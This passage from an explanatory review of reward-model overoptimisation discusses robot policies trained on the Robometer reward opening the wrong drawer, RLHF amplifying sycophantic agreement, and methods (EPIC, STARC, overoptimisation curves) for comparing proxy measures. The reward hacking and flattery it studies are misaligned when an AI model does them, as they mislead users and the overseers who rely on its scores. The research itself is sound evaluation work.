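An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. Under light training, such agreement becomes more common if the reward model scores it higher on average than a correction.

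The supervised starting policy's successes had a mean Robometer score of 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all its attempts 0.32. With b = 5, the formula makes successes about 6.4 per cent more common and wrong-drawer failures about 5.8 per cent more common. The slightly higher score for successes makes little difference because 69 per cent of the starting policy's attempts were other failures, with a mean score of about 0.18, and both higher-scoring outcomes replace some of these.

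The training method had no explicit penalty of this kind, so the formula is only an approximation. To test it, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their mean score rose by as much as it had in training. This predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, compared with average rises of 10.0 and 10.2 points in the eight Robometer runs. For the completion runs, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9 ± 3.3 points. Reweighting can only make existing behaviours more or less common, while real training also produces new ones.

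Success may not keep rising if training pushes harder towards the top scores. In a simpler experiment, the researchers froze the robot's network and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that the network turns into movements. In one run on Robometer, the mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. The selector settled on the highest-scoring sequences, which mostly led the robot to open the wrong drawer. A team tracking the success rate would have noticed the problem in this run, but not in the runs of the main experiment.

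### Why Robometer's accuracy gave no warning

A common test of a reward model is how often it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer reached 0.850 on the attempts from the supervised start. It reached 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures alone, hardly better than guessing, and 0.914 against other failures.

The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. There were 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others:

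(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, making the first term zero, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. In the warm-start study the ranking was reversed: the figure was 0.372 against wrong-drawer failures and 0.813 overall. Among nearly 21,000 attempts, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-drawer failures.

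This weakness varies by task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) ranked attempts at a range of robot tasks by their final scores. All of the attempts in Robometer's top tenth were fully completed, compared with 47 per cent of a random selection. But of 33 attempts that completed none of the task, 21 per cent scored at least as high as the median completed attempt. General-purpose models not specially trained as robot reward models also tended to give credit when the robot put an object in the wrong place.

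Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions to test whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, scores fell to about 0.01, so the score clearly depends on the kind of task. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one (0.75 versus 0.60). Subtracting the score under the top-drawer instruction from the score under the correct instruction worsened the ranking of successes against wrong-drawer failures.

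Liang and colleagues had tried to prevent errors of this type by pairing some training videos with instructions from other tasks and setting the target progress to zero. They had also noticed that RoboReward often gave the top score when a robot picked up the wrong object. In their own test on a physical robot, a policy trained with Robometer reached 85 per cent success, against 55 per cent with RoboReward. The drawer results suggest that the mismatched instructions weren't enough. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

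### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues also tested the explanation on a second task, because an explanation fitted only to the drawer results afterwards would be less convincing. In this task, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block near a decoy cube that is either almost the same red or clearly blue.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, it largely kept reaching for the same place and so stacked the other cube. Stacking the decoy therefore replaces stacking the target, so the relevant comparison is between their scores. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the lower position, whichever cube was used, except when the decoy was blue. In that case, the score depended more on which cube was stacked than on its position.

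Before each set of three Robometer runs, the researchers recorded a prediction for that arrangement:

| Arrangement | Mean score, target stacked | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, all attempts | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in upper position, red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.33 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in lower position, red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.34 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
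| Target in upper position, red and blue decoys mixed | 0.67 | about 0.45 | 0.30 | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Training on the simulator's record of success removed decoy stacks in the first arrangement too, so the reward had caused their increase there, not the difficulty of the task. Robometer training raised success to 88 per cent in the second arrangement and 84 per cent in the third. The same reward model was therefore harmful or very useful depending on where the cubes stood.

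The predictions depended on choosing the right comparison. In the second and third arrangements, decoy stacks scored well above the mean for all attempts, so the researchers would have predicted an increase in both if they had used the rule from the drawer task. They had settled on the other comparison before training because they had seen how the starting policy chose a cube. A team that misjudged which outcomes replace each other could make the wrong prediction from the same scores.

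Luo and colleagues recommend this comparison as a check before any training. A team runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, and sees whether a known wrong behaviour scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, though they made two of those predictions after training. It was also right on video of the physical robot, where the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures had a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts.

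### Changing the reward

If wrong-drawer failures grow because they earn a high score, removing that score should stop the growth. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the recorded positions for each of the eight frames, but put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started. They then rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed it beside a closed middle drawer and an upper drawer that hadn't moved.

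On the supervised start's attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes stayed at 0.61. Three policies trained on the re-rendered reward gained 14.1 points in success, and their wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as the policies trained on completion. On the physical robot, the policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69 per cent, training on the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent.

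The new policies also gained 0.127 on the original Robometer score. The policies trained directly on that score gained 0.137 in the first five runs and 0.124 over all eight. A policy could therefore get a high Robometer score without opening the wrong drawer, and comparing policies on that score gives almost no reason to prefer the safer ones.

Two controls show that the details of the repair matter. When the researchers rendered the final scene a second time without moving anything back, wrong-drawer failures rose as before. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer that far, so almost every success earned no reward, and training reduced the number of successes to 25.

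The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer task was tested on a physical robot. The repair needs a simulator that can restore a scene and move selected objects, which most applications of reward models lack. The check can work without one, because people could watch videos to label the 120 to 512 attempts it used, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run. They would still have to know which wrong behaviour to look for, and the starting policy would have to show it often enough to estimate its score. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, a behaviour that never occurs at the start does not grow, although real training might still introduce it.

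## Which further tests can show that one measure is better than another?

In the drawer experiments, the simulator recorded which drawer the robot had opened, so the researchers could see that training on Robometer had gone wrong. Most teams have no such record, only a few imperfect measures, a policy trained on each, and a table in which each policy may well score best on the measure it was trained on. Further tests can help them choose between the measures, but most of these tests need something that isn't in the table, such as a trusted judge.

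### Treating each measure in turn as the truth

The cheapest test needs only the cross-evaluation table, with the starting policy as an extra row. The team pretends that measure i is the true objective and calculates how much of the possible gain a policy trained on measure k would have delivered:

(F(k,i) − F(0,i)) / (F(i,i) − F(0,i))

The denominator is the gain of policy i, which was trained on the measure assumed to be true. A result of 1 means that training on the wrong measure produced the same gain, 0 means that it produced no gain, and a negative number means that it lowered the score. A result above 1 means that policy k beat policy i on policy i's own measure.

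In the chatbot example, if users want detail, policy B, which was trained on friendliness, achieves (6 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 20 per cent of the possible gain. If users want friendliness, policy A, which was trained on detail, achieves (4 − 5)/(9 − 5), or −25 per cent. A team that finds both objectives equally plausible would do better to train on friendliness, because it still gains a little if it guesses wrong.

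Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this ratio to estimate policy regret, which they define as

(best score − policy's score) / (best score − worst score).

All three scores are on the true measure, and the best and worst policies must be no further from the starting policy in KL distance than the policy under test. Nobody can find those two policies for a language model, so the researchers calculated the ratio instead. A high ratio means low regret.

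To get many cases with a known truth, the researchers trained ten reward models from the same language model and the same human and AI preference judgements, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served as the truth once, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers optimised a policy for each reward model in two ways. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n responses, here 1,280. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that they used without a KL penalty, changes the network itself.

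They wanted to know whether a reward model's accuracy predicts regret. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs that the proxy puts in the same order as the supposed truth. These are the correlations between accuracy and the ratio:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (uses the values) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (uses ranks) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall (uses the order of pairs) | 0.66 | 0.47 |

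More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies, but training on the most accurate one would often miss the best policy. Wen and colleagues scored this choice 1 if the resulting policy ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, whereas choosing at random from nine policies would average about 0.31.

The PPO figures are fairly uncertain. In an appendix, the Spearman correlation for the same reward models is 0.48 without a KL penalty, instead of 0.61. The 90 pairs also share ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments.

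In theory, accuracy could be all a team needs. If a proxy equals the truth plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

accuracy = 1 − arctan(noise SD / truth SD)/180°

real share of any proxy gain = truth variance / (truth variance + noise variance),

where SD is the standard deviation. A 75 per cent accurate proxy has as much noise as truth, so half of any gain is real. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 90 per cent of the gain is real. Two equally accurate proxies would always be equally good to train on.

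The experimental results didn't fit this rule. When the reward model with no reversed labels served as the truth, the true score hardly fell as best-of-n sampling became stronger. With a reward model that had 15 per cent of its labels reversed as the truth, it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some of similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues suggest that the errors weren't simply independent noise.

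Testing accuracy on five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the Spearman correlation, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Accuracy predicted regret much less well for reward models trained on different portions of the data than for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

This test works only if the true objective resembles at least one of the measures. If every measure scores long answers higher but users want short ones, each proxy will look harmless no matter which measure is treated as the true objective.

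### Varying how hard the policy is trained

A cross-evaluation table captures one moment in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a way to follow the whole process. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. They then plotted both scores against the policy's KL distance from its starting point. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula fits the gold curve:

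gold gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL distance, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β.

Comparing two measures at a single distance can mislead, because their curves can cross. Suppose a reference measure gives α = 1 and β = 0.1 for policies trained on measure 1, and α = 0.8 and β = 0.05 for policies trained on measure 2. At d = 3, the gains are 2.1 and 1.95, so measure 1 looks better. At d = 8, they are 1.6 and 3.2, so measure 2 looks better. If the team can stop training at any distance, it should use measure 2, whose best gain is 3.2, against 2.5 for measure 1.

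Best-of-n sampling makes such curves fairly easy to produce, because one batch of responses covers every value of n. They still take a lot of computing. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, generated 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, so evaluating one reward model took more than 500,000 answers. They reduced each pair of curves to one number, the degree of overoptimisation:

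area between the proxy and gold curves / area under the gold curve

A value of 0 means that the curves coincide. Because the problems were mathematical, the researchers could use the correctness of the final answer as the truth, in addition to a gold reward model. Across 14 publicly available reward models, a lower degree of overoptimisation was associated with better policies, and for PPO it accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in performance. Some agreement was to be expected, since one of the two test sets was the same 500 problems. The results on the other test set, which came from Chinese college entrance exams, are better evidence.

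The researchers then tested 16 benchmark designs to find one that could predict the degree of overoptimisation with little compute. The worst design compared correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from GPT-4, and barely predicted it. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for correct solutions that a model wrote step by step, so a reward model could do well by preferring short answers. The best designs compared several correct and incorrect answers from many language models.

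A benchmark design that predicted overoptimisation better didn't always predict policy performance better. One design accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in overoptimisation but only 74 per cent of the variation in PPO results, while another reached 83 per cent on PPO. Kim and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimisation as a tool, not the goal. The advice is sensible because that degree depends on the training method, but with at most 14 reward models, the gap between 74 and 83 per cent could easily be due to chance.

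A measure can also change during a project. In iterated training, people judge the newest policy's outputs, and the team retrains the reward model on those judgements and then runs another round of policy training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds with a gold reward model in place of human judges, using eight seeds for most settings. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

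The best method trained each reward model on all the judgements so far and restarted the policy from its original starting point. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor did much worse, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the last two rounds. A team comparing two measures should therefore start both policies from the same point. It should also repeat the comparison after retraining either measure, because the earlier curve applies only to the version before retraining.

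Like Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues used the gold model to label the training data as well, so more labels were bound to bring the proxies closer to that model. Real curves are only as reliable as their reference measure, which may have the same faults as the proxy.

### Comparing measures without training policies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, argue that a trained policy is poor evidence about the measure it trained on, because training can fail with the right measure or succeed with a wrong one. Suppose a user prefers room A to room B and room B to room C, but the robot's measure ranks them A, C, B. The robot will correctly go to room A, and the error will stay hidden until room A is locked and the robot goes to room C, which the user likes least.

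Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), calculates a distance between two reward functions directly. It begins by removing differences that can't affect the best policy, such as the bonus for approaching the charging dock discussed earlier. If R(s,a,s′) is the reward when action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, the standardised reward is

R(s,a,s′) + γ·mean R(s′,A,Y) − mean R(s,A,Y) − γ·mean R(X,A,Y).

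X and Y are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and each mean is over those draws. If someone adds a bonus of γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the extra amounts in the four terms cancel exactly.

The team then applies both standardised rewards to a collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and calculates their correlation ρ. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues give an example with two rewards, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy on a small grid if the robot always moves as intended. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, a correlation of about 0.85. The difference matters if the floor is slippery, because the best policy for Cliff then takes a longer route to avoid falling.

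Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the loss from training on the wrong reward, if training is perfect and the coverage distribution includes the transitions the trained policies make. But the bound is loose. With rewards of plus or minus 1 and γ = 0.99, it rules out no possible loss unless the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above about 0.97 even with ideal coverage.

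The choice of transitions can change the answer completely. Gleave and colleagues show this with a reward they designed to fool such methods. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot in a maze, where it pays more than the real goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from random movement, from an expert, and from a mixture of both. The last column gives the true score of policies trained on each reward, averaged over nine seeds:

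| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random or expert movement alone, Mirage looks like the best substitute for the true reward. Only the mixture of the two visited the remote spot often enough to expose Mirage's flaw. Training a policy on Mirage also exposes the flaw, because optimisation pushes the policy towards high rewards, so a team that has the resources to train policies has good reason to do that as well.

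EPIC draws X and Y independently, so it computes rewards for impossible moves, such as jumping from the kitchen to the attic in one step. A learned reward may give meaningless values for these moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) proposed a later distance, DARD, which draws the next states from a model of where actions lead. This keeps the comparison closer to familiar situations, but it requires a reasonably accurate model of the environment.

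STARC, a family of distances from Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024), ignores another irrelevant difference between rewards. Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time. One reward gives 1 point for every push, and another gives 2 points if the door opens and nothing if it doesn't. Every policy has the same expected score under both, yet EPIC can assign them a nonzero distance. STARC treats them as the same because it takes the environment's transition probabilities into account.

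STARC also sets both an upper and a lower limit on the largest loss, measured by one reward, from switching to a policy that another reward rates at least as high. If the distance between the two rewards is small, no such switch loses much, and if it is large, at least one loses a lot. EPIC provides only an upper limit. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can provide a lower limit for every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC can provide one because it is calculated for a fixed environment, so the distance between the same two rewards may change if the environment changes, for example when a wall is moved.

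A simpler alternative compares rankings of whole attempts. Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* adopted it the following year. It takes recorded attempts that share a starting state, ranks them under the learned and true rewards, and calculates

(pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

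The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. The 2026 paper uses 500 attempts and argues that the coefficient covers the whole ranking, whereas a trained policy tests only the top of it. But a coefficient that covers the whole ranking can hide the most important error. If a learned reward puts the attempt that is worst under the true reward first and orders the other 499 perfectly, the coefficient is still 0.992, although training would steer the policy towards that worst attempt. The recorded attempts also came from policies that were learning the true reward, so they might rarely show the tricks that a faulty reward would encourage.

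The same formula works on policies, using two columns of a cross-evaluation table. In the vacuum example, dust and photo rating rank the three policies in the same order, so their coefficient is 1. Floor area ranks them in the reverse order, so its coefficient with each of the other two measures is −1. Three policies are far too few for these coefficients to establish much.

None of these distances or coefficients can show which of two proxies is better without a third measure to compare them with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards that are close together and trusting the larger groups more, which helps only if the rewards in a group don't share a fault. A sounder suggestion is to carefully build one substitute for the true reward. If the substitute is within ε of the true reward, every other reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute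 plus ε.

### Judges that took no part in training

If a policy has learned to exploit quirks of its training measure, a judge without those quirks should be less likely to overrate it. The three-judge panel in the rubric experiments and the fixed card tasks in Habitats were both outside checks of this kind.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* applied the idea to robots that train with simulated people. The researchers built the simulated drivers for training from 40 recordings of motorway traffic and those for evaluation from 20 others, and split the handover data in the same way. They tested whether the simulated people who looked most human also trained the best robots. For each measure of human likeness, they calculated the regret from choosing the model it rated highest. Regret is 0 if that model trained the best policy and 1 if it trained the worst.

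No measure of human likeness was reliable in both tasks. One measure averaged the differences between simulated and real people on features such as speed and acceleration. Its regret was 0.00 in driving and 1.00 in the handover task. All 14 versions of the Fréchet distance that the researchers tried picked the worst handover partner. In driving, the Fréchet distance had a regret between 0.00 and 0.85, depending on how they summarised the trajectories.

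The driver that the feature comparison picked is also surprising because it had a crash rate of 63 per cent. The researchers suggest that difficult partners may teach a policy to cope with trouble. But difficulty alone wasn't enough, since drivers that accelerated and steered at random crashed even more often and trained poor policies.

The scoring method may explain part of this result. Each policy's overall score was its average against eight evaluation drivers, five of which were modelled on the crash-prone types, so experience with erratic traffic was an advantage. Scores against a single driver avoid this problem. Against the evaluation version of IDM, a well-behaved driver model that hardly ever crashed, the policy trained with IDM averaged 26.9, and five policies trained with other drivers did better. A policy may therefore learn more from training with a different type of driver,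 even when the type it will meet is known.

The study varied the training partner, not the reward measure, and its judges were models, often of the same type as the training partners. But it does support distinguishing how closely something resembles the truth from how well a policy learns from it, and this distinction also applies to rewards. The sparse charging-dock reward, for example, scores the task exactly but gives little guidance.

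Human judges would be more independent, but they can share a measure's faults, for instance by also preferring long and confident answers. They need to see enough of the behaviour to notice mistakes, and they shouldn't know which policy produced it. Their instructions also matter, since the three-judge panel reversed most of its verdicts when it worked without the rubric.

### A worked design for two measures

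Suppose the vacuum cleaner team wants to choose between training on floor area (measure 1) and on dust collected (measure 2). As its reference measure, it picks a rating from 0 to 10 by inspectors who visit each flat after cleaning. The inspectors lower the rating for dirt, damage and moved furniture, and don't know which policy cleaned the flat. The team writes down the following decisions before training:

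- Both measures get the same starting policy, training budget and tuning effort.
- A difference of less than 0.5 points on the reference is too small to matter.
- The final checkpoint of each run decides the result. Two earlier checkpoints go to the inspectors as well, to show whether the curves cross.
- Nobody uses the inspectors' ratings to tune a policy or choose a checkpoint.
- The team counts broken objects separately, and rejects any measure whose policies break more than the starting policy does.

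Before spending money on training, the team can also check, as Luo and colleagues recommend, whether attempts that break something already score well on either measure.

If ratings vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the team needs about 16 runs per measure to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points. With ten flats for each policy, the final checkpoints and the starting policy need 330 inspections. The earlier checkpoints need another 640, though the team could use fewer flats for those.

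Before looking at the inspectors' ratings, the team checks the ordinary cross-evaluation table. If policy 1 covers less floor than policy 2, the team should fix policy 1's training first, because a low rating for a poorly trained policy would be little evidence about whether floor area is a good measure.

If both policies lead on their own measures, the ratings can decide. In these invented results, the starting policy has a rating of 5.0, and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals:

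| Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | Train on floor area |
| 5.6 | 6.4 | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.4) | Train on dust |
| 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | Neither is better by enough to matter |
| 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.7) | Undecided, so train more runs |
| 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | Use neither |

In the third row, the interval lies within the margin of 0.5 points (its unrounded upper end is 0.46), so the team can pick whichever measure is cheaper. The last row has the same difference as the first, but both policies are worse than the one the team started with. Training on floor area only did less harm than training on dust, so the difference is not a reason to use it.

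The earlier checkpoints can show whether a win depends on the amount of training. If policy 1 is ahead after light training and policy 2 is ahead at the end, neither measure is better throughout, and the team should choose the measure and the stopping point together. The team would then need fresh runs and new flats to confirm that choice, because it would have used the first ratings to make it.
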